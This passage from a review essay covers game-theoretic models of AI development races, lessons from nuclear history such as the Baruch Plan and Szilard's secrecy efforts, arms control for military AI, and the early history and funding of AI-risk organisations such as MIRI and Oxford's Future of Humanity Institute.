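The teams all choose once, at the same time, so they cannot respond to a rival's behavior or lose a reputation for being careful. They also cannot make agreements, although the report recommends agreements as a way out of the equilibrium.

In the model, every team feels the same enmity, e, towards every other. This does not fit a race between two allied laboratories and a third in a hostile country, where it is unclear whose e should determine the result.

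The model also assumes that every competitor knows exactly how much risk a given level of safety carries. It therefore cannot account for Shulman and Armstrong's earlier point that the most optimistic competitor may take the lead.

Perhaps the most important simplification in c − s is that every precaution slows the team down. But some safety work also improves the product, because customers want a system that follows instructions and engineers waste less time on one that fails in predictable ways. If enough safety work were like this, a team could become safer and faster at once, and much of the race to the bottom would disappear.

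### Adding luck

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Research is less predictable, so Emery-Xu and colleagues added a number, m, that sets how *decisive* the race is. The higher m is, the less luck matters and the more likely a small advantage in performance is to bring victory. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 62 per cent of the time if m is 5 and more than 99 per cent if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of the 2013 model.

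Emery-Xu and colleagues' main finding is that the danger of public information depends on m, which measures how decisive a small lead is. In an example with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier than private information if m is above about 6, and safer if it is below. When luck matters, two states that know they are close have less reason to abandon precautions, since doing so barely improves their chances of winning. A state that knows it is far behind may give up. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about open information therefore depends on the assumption that small leads are decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to matter more late in a race, or when a new technology is a variation on an old one. They add that hype about rapid and certain progress can raise the risk by making a race seem more decisive than it is.

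Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated the size of their arsenal, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up. American officials had no reliable count, thought they were behind and built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union 4. The example fits the private-information case but does not test the model. It also shows a country building more missiles, which is different from making each one less safe.

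Another of their changes makes the race more dangerous. In the 2013 model, only the winner's carelessness could cause a disaster, but here both states run dangerous tests along the way, so the overall risk depends equally on each. With no information and maximum enmity, each state's safety falls to half of what it would otherwise have been, unless it was high enough to reach the limit of 1. Each state still bears all of the lost speed from its own precautions, but its rival's choices now determine half of the danger.

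Unlike the 2013 model, *The IAEA Solution* allows for a bargain in which the laggard promises not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If both gain by keeping the bargain, they don't need an outside enforcer. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is of certain sizes. A laggard that is very close behind may prefer to try to win.

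### When careless developers mostly hurt themselves

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaced the single choice with a race of many rounds. In its model, a population of 100 virtual developers meet in pairs, and those who do badly tend to copy those who do well. With this method, called *evolutionary game theory*, the model no longer has to assume that anyone works out an equilibrium.

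A developer can take precautions in every round, never take them, or take them in the first round and then copy what its opponent did in the previous round. Precautions take money and time. In the main example, a careless developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful one, so it would finish a 100-round race in about 67 rounds. But with probability p, it suffers a setback that wipes out its gains.

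Developers earn some income each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. In a short race, the prize outweighs this income. For example, a prize of 10,000 in a race of 100 rounds is worth 100 a round, compared with ordinary income of 4. Two thresholds can be stated in terms of v, the speed of a careless developer relative to a careful one.

Two developers share the prize if both are careful or both are careless, but the careless pair gets it v times as fast and loses it with probability p. The pair does better if both are careful when v(1 − p) < 1, or equivalently when p > 1 − 1/v. For v = 1.5, p must be above about 33 per cent.

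When developers imitate one another, care spreads only at a higher level of risk. A careful developer gets half the prize against another careful one and nothing against a careless one. A careless developer gets the whole prize against a careful one and half against another careless one, with both amounts again multiplied by v(1 − p). If the two types of opponent are equally common, care does better only when p is greater than 1 − 1/(3v), or 78 per cent for v = 1.5.

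When the risk of a setback from carelessness is between 33 and 78 per cent, developers drift into carelessness even though all would do better by being careful, so regulation helps. Above 78 per cent, they are careful without regulation. Below 33 per cent, Han and colleagues think safety rules would do harm, because the benefits of moving faster outweigh the occasional setback. With more than two competitors, the middle range extends upwards until developers are no longer careful voluntarily at any level of risk, since a larger group is more likely to include a careless developer who wins.

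In long races, by contrast, careful strategies usually spread. Over a million rounds, the same prize is worth only 0.01 a round, so steady income matters more than finishing first. Han and colleagues find cases in which developers are more careful than is good for them and a regulator should encourage risk. The outcome of a long race depends mainly on how likely others are to discover unsafe work, because a careless developer who is caught earns nothing that round.

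Later work examines how to avoid the harm caused by overly strict rules. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) compares punishing all unsafe developers with punishing only those that had voluntarily promised to be safe. Both policies reduce unsafe behaviour where it is a problem, but only the first also discourages useful risk-taking.

Han and colleagues' case against regulation depends on what they count as a loss. At v = 1.5 and a setback risk of 30 per cent, universal carelessness ranks above universal care, because 1.5 × 0.7 is 1.05. That ranking may be reasonable if the setback is a company losing its investment, but it is strange if the setback kills people outside the race. Han and colleagues report that the thresholds for short races stay the same when the competitors share the setback, but they still measure welfare as the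 competitors' average payoff. The results are most useful for races to lead one field of application, where, according to *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments*, the risk falls more on individual developers or users than on everyone collectively.

### Disaster worse than defeat

At maximum enmity in the 2013 model, a team considers losing to a rival just as bad as a disaster that ruins everyone. Much of the later work on states is about what changes if a government considers disaster much worse than losing.

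Katzke and Futerman give the simplest answer, the trust dilemma described earlier. In their model, a state does better by holding back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back too. The threshold is this low because Katzke and Futerman value mutual restraint at 10, far more than racing alone. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the threshold would be one in two. Their printed table has two of the payoffs the wrong way round, which would make holding back best whatever the rival did, but that is not what they argue.

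Katzke and Futerman also ask why arms control is rare if arms races are so wasteful. They adopt the answer of the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that an inspection must reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it exposes the state to attack. Katzke and Futerman expect superintelligence projects to be easier to inspect than AI in general, because they would need enormous data centres that look unlike civilian ones. They concede that this would change if developers could spread training over many sites or use much less computing power.

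*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries that each choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects risk. The report defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. If the advantage of being first is greater than the perceived risk of accelerating, both countries accelerate. If the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. In the basic game, exactly one of the two countries always builds the technology, so they can agree to slow down but not to forgo it. Katzke and Futerman assume that both countries can choose not to build it.

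In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a disaster must seem before a moratorium serves a state's own interest. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence, but the appendix includes all the algebra, so readers can check it.

Each state either pauses, which makes its AI completely safe, or races, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is worth −C, where C has no upper limit. Another parameter measures technological uncertainty, which determines how much racing improves the chance of winning.

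With equal capabilities, a winner who takes everything (W = 1) and low uncertainty (0.1), their formulas give the following:

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Each races whatever the other does |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause |
| Above about 8.9 | Each pauses whatever the other does |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the second a trust dilemma, so the old argument over which of them describes AI is about the value of one number. Restraint is easier if losing is less bad. With W at 0.7, the first boundary falls from 1.6 to 0.8. If racing carries a 5 per cent risk instead of 15, it rises to about 2.9. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimate for human extinction is often nearer 5.

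When capabilities are unequal, the leader may pause while the laggard races. Suppose that the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both paused, and that C is 2. The leader then prefers to pause even if its rival races, because its lead is large and a disaster would harm it more than the extra chance of winning would help it. The laggard races because that is its only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion, and it means that a responsible leader's restraint may not be enough.

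They argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and new AI safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but they don't show that a government would be willing to lose a race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion, that states will race however large the catastrophe. Suppose, as an invented example, that someone is sure to build the AI and that whoever does so creates the same 15 per cent risk of disaster for both sides. The winner gets the prize minus 15 per cent of the loss from a disaster, and the other state bears the same expected loss without the prize. Since the expected loss is the same either way, only the prize affects a state's decision to race. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses reduces the danger, so the possible loss also affects its decision. The two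 papers disagree mainly about whether one state's restraint makes the world any safer.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions the prisoner's dilemma for a different reason. In the usual payoff table, each side takes the other's choice as given. But if America's decision to race makes China more likely to race, America cannot treat China's choice as fixed when it counts the benefits of racing. The paper also argues that advocates of racing exaggerate what the winner would gain.

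### Rivals who can watch and respond

All these arguments change if developers can change course. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms earn profits continuously, and a disaster would end those profits permanently. If the leading firm pauses, the other catches up, and the two can then advance together no faster than safety research progresses. Neither has to trust the other's promises, because each can resume racing if the other does.

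Better safety research makes restraint easier to sustain but does not guarantee it. Even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms could, racing can remain an equilibrium if each firm expects the other to race. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the cost of a disaster, though, and firms that also cared about harm to others would find restraint easier.

This model also reverses the 2013 warning about information. Knowing that a rival is close gives a competitor reason to cut corners when each chooses only once, but in a continuing contest, seeing what a rival is doing lets competitors punish cheating. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that keep new systems secret for a fixed period before release. A longer delay lets a cheat build a larger lead before anyone responds, which makes restraint harder to maintain. Whether openness eases or intensifies a race therefore depends on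 whether the competitors have time to react.

Developers also hurry for reasons other than competition. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the incentive to race into impatience for future benefits, disregard for the danger imposed on others, and competition with rivals. An agreement between competitors would address the competition, but a developer with no competitors could still be impatient.

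## Nuclear weapons and other historical comparisons

Researchers looked to history to learn whether a government with a decisive new weapon would agree to give it up, which equations cannot show. They studied 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and proposed handing them to an international body. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes this as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race in a new technology.

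In the early 1970s *The Baruch Plan*, a study by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, recommended that Americans preparing for a second round of nuclear arms talks with the Soviet Union study the history of the plan's failure. About forty years later, people worried about AI also looked to history for lessons. In April 2014 the researcher Katja Grace asked a historian how the physicist Leo Szilard had tried to prepare for the bomb. Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* was part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) project on early efforts to avert predicted problems.

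### The Baruch Plan of 1946

Some people who knew about the bomb expected an arms race before the first test. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and negotiate international control. That September, two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, usually estimated twenty. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States.

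In March 1946 a group of consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer produced a detailed scheme, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They assumed that inspections alone would not work, so they proposed that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, own all the raw material for bombs and carry out all work with military applications. Countries could still run power stations on fuel that the authority had treated so that nobody could make a weapon from it. People wrongly thought this was technically possible. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no single power would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

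President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress, to present the American proposal. On 14 June Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment. Baruch had already changed the plan. According to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the consultants had relied on openness and cooperation to enforce it, while Baruch wanted swift punishment. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded five days later with his own plan.

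| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main control | UN authority owns mines, refineries and dangerous plants | UN authority runs only the most dangerous work; private firms mine and refine | A ban on atomic weapons |
| When America gives up its bombs | At the end of a series of stages | At the end, after a survey of Soviet resources | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
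| Violations | Openness gives warning | Punishment, possibly by atomic attack, with no veto | Each country's own laws; the veto stays |

Baruch and the Soviets argued mostly about the veto, which let a permanent member of the Security Council block action against itself. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, thought the argument was pointless because if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond however they liked, including by going to war.

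Wallace was more worried about the order of the steps. He compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its scientific progress and of its uranium supply. Under Baruch's plan, Moscow would have had to reveal both first. The United States could then have walked away after giving up very little, and would have kept making bombs in the meantime.

In December ten members of the commission voted for the plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto. The two superpowers had fewer than 20 bombs between them in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

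Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had several causes and removing one would probably not have saved the plan. Any series of stages would have favoured one side at some point. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb. The United States had sent much of its army home and wanted atomic weapons to protect Europe. Stalin had fully committed himself to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe think only very different circumstances could have produced an agreement, such as Stalin's death in 1945, equal military strength, or leaders who were far more afraid of an arms race.

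Zaidi and Dafoe still draw some encouragement from the episode. A proposal that would normally look naive can become official policy when a technology is shocking enough and ordinary politics has just failed. It can even win over people who care mainly about national power, though they give up easily, as Baruch and Truman did. Scientists can shape what governments propose. Zaidi and Dafoe also suggest approaching officials who are about to retire, because Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, made his strongest case for international control just before he left office.

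Their warning about secrecy is the best supported of these lessons, because they can trace secrecy's effects step by step. Groves believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and that America and its allies could buy up the rest of the world's supply. Because the buying was secret, few people could question his estimate that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. Truman believed the estimate, so he had little reason to bargain away the American monopoly.

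Some of the other lessons are harder to support if the plan would have failed anyway. Zaidi and Dafoe describe Baruch's vanity, Truman's inattention and a series of diplomatic blunders, but in that case we can't tell from the plan's failure how much any of these mattered. Zaidi and Dafoe recognise this difficulty and advise readers to study how people reasoned at each stage instead of treating the outcome as the evidence. They also had much less historical research to draw on about Moscow than about Washington.

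The same history includes people who wanted supremacy or war. Groves told Congress in January 1946 that America needed either an enforceable world agreement or exclusive supremacy for itself and its dependable allies. Several generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, wanted America to threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute America's restraint partly to a public tired of fighting and partly to weakness, since the United States had 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and did not know where the Soviet plants were.

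### Szilard and the physicists' secrets

Grace's 72-page study of Szilard drew on primary and secondary sources and two interviews. It checked a story that people had told as an example to follow, in which Szilard foresaw nuclear weapons years ahead and succeeded in reducing the danger. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises the findings, which give much stronger support to his foresight than to his success in reducing the danger.

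Szilard predicted that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than any before. He patented the idea secretly in 1934, but the patent neither kept the technology hidden nor alerted the armed forces. He then persuaded other physicists to withhold sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused and published. According to MIRI, that publication caused several powers to start nuclear programmes. Szilard and Einstein's warning to Roosevelt in 1939 led to a committee, but apparently not to the later surge in American work. The secrecy probably slowed the German project, though the project fell far behind for other reasons.

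*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) gives an example of how hard it is to judge the effects of secrecy. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a finding that graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly, so they depended on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Secrecy may not explain the Germans' mistake, because Soviet physicists published the correct result in a prominent journal and the Germans seem not to have noticed.

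Joliot-Curie's refusal is an example of what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. When anyone can act alone, the person most optimistic about the consequences decides for everybody. Fermi avoided this in March 1939, when he wanted to publish but Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him and he accepted their decision.

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis are more pessimistic about what scientists can do. In a report that Langosco (2022) reviews in *Linkpost*, they conclude that Szilard and his colleagues failed to influence decisions about the bomb. Langosco agrees that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they work with, but is not convinced that only those who hold power can reliably affect decisions.

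### Ord on spies and imagined rivals

Ord asked what people developing other world-changing technologies could learn from the making of the atomic bomb. He looked at the programmes of all five major powers in the Second World War, which gave him more to compare than most students of the bomb have. His report relies heavily on two histories by Richard Rhodes and on a history of the US Atomic Energy Commission. It appeared in November 2022, but he had probably done much of the work years earlier, because it gives prices in 2016 dollars and cites a web page he read in March 2016.

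Money was not the main obstacle to building an atomic bomb. The American programme cost $1.83 billion, about nine days of the country's war spending, and Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets. One of the most valuable secrets was that a bomb could be built at a reasonable cost. The Soviet Union expanded its programme as soon as the bombing of Hiroshima showed that this was possible.

Ord cites estimates that spying on the American atomic bomb project saved the Soviet Union one or two years, and reckons that key ideas leaked between two months and two years after each breakthrough. Some people had suggested building powerful AI first and making it safe just before it reached general intelligence. Ord replies that even a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would then have rivals close behind and almost no time to spare. Such fast leaks are compatible with the leads of several years that Shulman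 and Armstrong had pointed to, because the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and factories after stealing the designs.

The 2013 race model suggested that competitors who know more about one another may take greater risks. Ord describes an episode in which ignorance was the problem. Although Germany had no working reactor, American scientists feared in late 1942 that it had been running one for years and might poison Allied food with radioactive material. By mid-1943 some of them were working out which materials their own side could best use as poison. Ord does not conclude that openness is always safer, because if the Germans had known in 1942 how serious the American programme was, they would very likely have expanded their own instead of cutting it back.

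Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists had joined to beat Germany to the bomb, and Einstein later regretted his part when he learned that the Germans had not come close to building one. Ord still thinks the race was reasonable given what people knew at the time. Those who want their own side to win at AI can fairly cite that judgement, but they would also have to explain why their estimate of their rival's progress is better than the Allies' estimate of Germany's.

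Ord is more critical of how the Manhattan Project handled safety. The physicists who calculated that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere worked in secret, without outside review, on a weapon their country badly wanted. In 1954 their successors at Los Alamos assumed that one form of lithium would not add to the explosion in a hydrogen bomb test, and the explosion was three times as large as they had predicted. Ord concludes that the atmosphere calculation deserved less trust than it got, and suggests that a separate team should have had the job of arguing against going ahead.

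### Arms control for military AI

In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, the legal scholar Maas (2019) focuses on weapons and other military uses of AI, and uses three theories to draw lessons from the history of nuclear arms control. From the first he concludes that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions support them. From the second he concludes that organised communities of experts can initiate arms control. The third theory holds that some accidents are normal, because complex systems will produce them however careful the operators are. Maas expects many military AI systems to have such accidents, so he thinks a promise of "meaningful human control" is largely inadequate.

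Maas's finding about experts is welcome in a field made up of experts, including Maas himself, who was affiliated with the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. The example of the atomic scientists in 1946 is a reason for caution, because they failed to get international control even though they were famous, well organised and united behind it.

The literature on arms control also covers weapons other than nuclear ones. CNAS (2021) mentions the debates around 1900 over submarines, exploding bullets, poison gas and weapons dropped from the air, which had mixed results. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) think that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but that limits on particular uses may be possible. The publisher's summary of their report (CNAS, 2022) contrasts the remarkably successful ban on permanently blinding lasers with failed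 attempts to restrain submarine warfare and the bombing of cities.

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) attributes such results to how desirable and how feasible a limit is. A government finds a limit desirable if the weapon seems more horrible than useful. This helps explain the lasers, but it is discouraging for limits on AI because armed forces expect the technology to be useful for almost everything.

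### What 43 studies use the nuclear comparison for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language studies that draw on nuclear history to advise on AI, found by searching academic databases and the web. The studies fall into four groups: the early years of a new technology, international strategy, institutions and treaties, and domestic safety rules. Many discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, as a model for AI, and most of those also stress its limits.

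Shulman and Armstrong drew the analogy in 2011, so it helped to form the race argument. But only a few of the works that Hatz discusses date from 2018 or earlier, and most of the detailed historical research came after the argument had a name and a research agenda.

Hatz finds that scholars tend to share Scharre's view that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a specific weapon. Many prefer the term "technology race", but accept that there may be an arms race in military AI. The choice of term affects what people think countries would lose by agreeing to stop. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* describes arms races as spirals of spending that often bring neither side an advantage, so both would gain by stopping. But a country that stopped building AI would also give up any benefits AI brings to its hospitals and factories.

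Some of the studies use other comparisons. A study by Barnhart, which Hatz cites, looks at the space race, in which the United States and the Soviet Union competed partly for prestige. Two governments that want prestige may keep racing even if neither expects a military advantage. Designers of institutions for AI have borrowed from civil aviation, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and CERN, the European physics laboratory.

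Hatz defends the nuclear analogy against critics who say the two technologies are too different. Hatz argues that the history provides a vocabulary for thinking about deterrence and stability, shows what is unlikely to work, and makes bold proposals respectable because governments once took similar ones seriously. The last point has more to do with persuasion than evidence. Truman's government proposed international ownership of uranium, which shows that a government can propose such a thing, but not that it would work.

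### Which differences matter

A difference between AI and nuclear weapons may make an agreement less valuable, or it may only make a worthwhile agreement harder to reach. Critics of the analogy often don't distinguish between these two effects.

AI's many uses weaken the case for banning it altogether much more than the case for limiting the most dangerous systems. The planners of 1946 faced a milder version of this problem, because people expected atomic energy to bring cheap electricity and new medicines. The planners proposed controlling atomic energy instead of simply banning it. But enforcing limits on AI requires telling permitted systems from forbidden ones, which is harder with software than with missiles.

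Private companies develop most AI, while governments paid for and controlled early nuclear technology. This difference makes international agreement harder, because a government can promise only what it can make its companies do. It hardly affects the case for an agreement, because private ownership doesn't make a dangerous system safer.

The materials for AI may also be harder to detect than those for nuclear weapons. Computer chips are not radioactive, and once somebody releases a trained model, others can run it without training it again. Hatz reports that one author, Baker, thinks concentrating on chips could reduce the problem to a size inspectors have handled before, while others are sceptical. If nobody can detect cheating, a treaty may leave the side that complies worse off than no treaty would. The difficulty of detection would then weaken the case for signing, though it would also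 be a reason to do more research on inspection.

Zaidi and Dafoe point out that once a country can retaliate after a surprise attack, more nuclear weapons add little to its security. They see no such limit for AI, which means that rivals have more to gain both from a truce and from breaking one. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. If they are right, the lack of such a limit is a serious obstacle to a similar agreement on AI.

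After Hiroshima, everyone had the same understanding of the danger of nuclear weapons, but governments may have to decide about AI without a shared understanding of its danger. An agreement is less necessary if those who doubt the danger are right, but their doubts only delay it if they are wrong. Agreement may be easier in other respects, since Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers were less directly opposed than in 1946 and knew more about each other.

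### Few cases, all of them famous

Ord recounts that Ernest Rutherford, the leading atomic scientist of the day, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" just before Szilard thought of the chain reaction, and infers that confident dismissals by experts are weak evidence. But historians know about Szilard because he was right. To judge how weak the evidence is, one would also have to count the ideas that experts dismissed and that came to nothing, which rarely get case studies. Hatz's review has a similar bias. It left out work that made no recommendations for AI, so the 43 it covers would not include a scholar who studied the bomb and decided that it had no lessons for AI.

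Knowing the outcome also distorts judgement. Ord thinks Bohr's plan to bring in the Soviet Union had little downside, since Soviet spies already had the secrets. Churchill, who rejected the plan, did not know that. Ord concedes that the plan may not have been a good idea given the information available in 1944.

Writers have also drawn different lessons from a single case, the Baruch Plan. Boudreaux and colleagues take it as a warning against treaties that lock in one country's lead. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty, so a treaty should make giving it up politically easier. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that limited, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a powerful monopoly. All three readings fit the facts, so the plan's failure alone cannot show which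 is right.

More historical cases would help, especially less dramatic ones. Ord suggests radar, the human genome project and semiconductors, which improved gradually and in many places at once. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest the naval treaties of the 1920s and the attempts to put aviation under international control. The arms control studies have an advantage because they compare successes with failures. Comparing blinding lasers with submarines, for example, can suggest what a successful ban needs, which more research on the Baruch and Gromyko plans of 1946 cannot do by itself.

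## The groups and funders behind the early work, 2000 to 2017

The 2013 race model and *Superintelligence* came from the same Oxford institute, whose staff later wrote much of the historical work on the atomic bomb. The institute was one of eight small organisations that did most of the early thinking about the risks of advanced AI.

| Organisation | Began | Main people | Main work up to 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
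| Singularity Institute (MIRI from 2013), United States | 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian and Sabine Atkins | Friendly AI, later the mathematics of AI safety |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2005 | Nick Bostrom | Human enhancement, existential risk, then AI |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, United States | 2011 | Seth Baum, Tony Barrett | Risk analysis covering many dangers |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | 2012 | Huw Price, Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn | Existential risk in general |
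| Foundational Research Institute, Europe | 2013 | Brian Tomasik and others | Preventing suffering on a vast scale |
| Future of Life Institute, United States | 2014 | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and three others | Conferences, open letters and grants |
| AI Impacts, United States | 2014 | Katja Grace, Paul Christiano | Forecasts of when and how advanced AI might arrive |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | 2016 | Huw Price | Effects of AI on society |

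People at the eight organisations came to the subject of rival developers and states from philosophy, computing and the study of catastrophes, and none of the organisations began as a centre for international politics.

### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. According to MIRI, they wanted to speed up the arrival of machines smarter than people. Over the next three years Yudkowsky came to think that such machines would not share human values unless somebody worked out how to give them those values, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem.

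The institute's tax forms suggest a less abrupt change. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, on the Timelines wiki, gives the institute's declared purpose from 2000 to 2006 as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The institute reworded this in 2007, 2010 and 2013, adding a research community, then human survival, then advice to researchers, leaders and the public. No version mentions rival developers or agreements between countries. The 2013 wording allows for the institute to "implement a smarter-than-human intelligence" itself if necessary, which would have made it a competitor in the race. That fits the local strategy Yudkowsky had described in 2008, in which one capable team builds such an intelligence first.

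The institute had little money. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched $100,000 of other people's donations in the winter of 2005 to 2006 and joined its board of advisers. In 2009 the institute reported the theft of $118,803, more than Thiel's first match. Five years after that match, Edwin Evans and Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, matched up to $125,000. Thiel's foundation gave $1,627,000 in total, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*.

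The institute's audience was larger than its budget suggests. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012, and Yudkowsky started the online forum LessWrong in 2009. Many of the institute's visiting fellows had first heard of it through LessWrong. Not everyone in this circle was worried about AI. *The Singularity Wars*, a participant's account, mentions that the futurist Ray Kurzweil was active in the institute and was also the driving force behind Singularity University, which had quite different aims.

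### Oxford's turn from human enhancement to AI

The fullest history of the Future of Humanity Institute is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) by Sandberg, one of its first employees, who warns that the account "will not be unbiased, nor complete". The main outside account is *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* by the journalist Tom Ough, who interviewed former staff. The two agree on the main events but are not fully independent, because Ough interviewed Sandberg and quotes his history. The magazine that published Ough's article also discloses that it receives money from Open Philanthropy, which became the institute's largest funder.

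Money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, made the institute possible. Staff used to say that the university had seated Bostrom next to Martin at a donors' dinner. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, found only second-hand evidence for the story, and Bostrom says there was no single turning point. Sandberg puts the institute's share of Martin's money at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, less than 2 per cent of the gift. It paid for a director and a handful of researchers, three of them salaried in the early years.

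From 2006 to 2008, the European Union funded their first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement, which means using drugs or other technology to improve people's abilities. The project was unrelated to AI, and Sandberg recalls that researchers sometimes had to work on less relevant topics to pay the bills. In 2008 they also held a conference on global catastrophic risks, where Yudkowsky spoke and AI was one of several subjects.

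The Future of Humanity Institute shifted its focus toward AI around 2010. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence*. Sandberg says staff also saw less to gain from work on human enhancement, because the academic debate had settled into fixed positions and AI looked more urgent. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference devoted to AI. Attendees received an early manuscript of Bostrom's book, and Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave a talk. The institute then hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on technical AI safety.

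Ough describes the same sequence and adds an outside cause, the recovery of AI research from a long slump. Neither account mentions a donor who asked for the change. The institute's second large grant from Martin's school, £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014, funded research on long-range technological change in general. So Bostrom and his colleagues had made AI their main subject and published the race model before anyone offered large sums for work on AI risk.

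Sandberg also writes that the institute noticed the danger of race dynamics early, and the 2013 model supports this. The claim that it saw the international side of AI competition early is weaker, because Sandberg's example is a 2018 study of China. Shulman and Armstrong's 2011 abstract would be a better example. But GiveWell's 2015 review of AI risk reported that scenarios in which states use AI as a weapon, or upset nuclear deterrence by appearing about to do so, had "not been a major focus" at either MIRI or the Oxford institute. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to the reviewers and later a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested that this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks.

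Sandberg attributes 60 per cent of the institute's income from 2005 to 2016 to Martin's school, 20 per cent to the insurer Amlin, which paid £0.9 million for work on the risks of shared catastrophe models, and 20 per cent to private donors. These shares add up to 100 per cent without the European Union's money or the $1.8 million that the institute's researchers won from the Future of Life Institute in 2015, so they probably cover only some kinds of income. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) put the yearly budget at about £1 million and said that academic grants supplied most of it.

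The institute grew late, peaking at around 40 staff just before the pandemic. By then its largest team worked on AI governance. Sandberg blames its closure in 2024 on gradual suffocation by the bureaucracy of Oxford's philosophy faculty, which had frozen its hiring and fundraising. Ough reports the same complaint from other staff but also quotes a former colleague, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Sandberg's insider history is more reliable on what the institute worked on than on why it quarrelled with the university. It also tends to credit the institute, even on small points. For example, Sandberg describes the blog Overcoming Bias, from which LessWrong grew, as something the institute started, while the Timelines wiki names only Robin Hanson, a research associate at the institute.

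### Cambridge and the smaller groups

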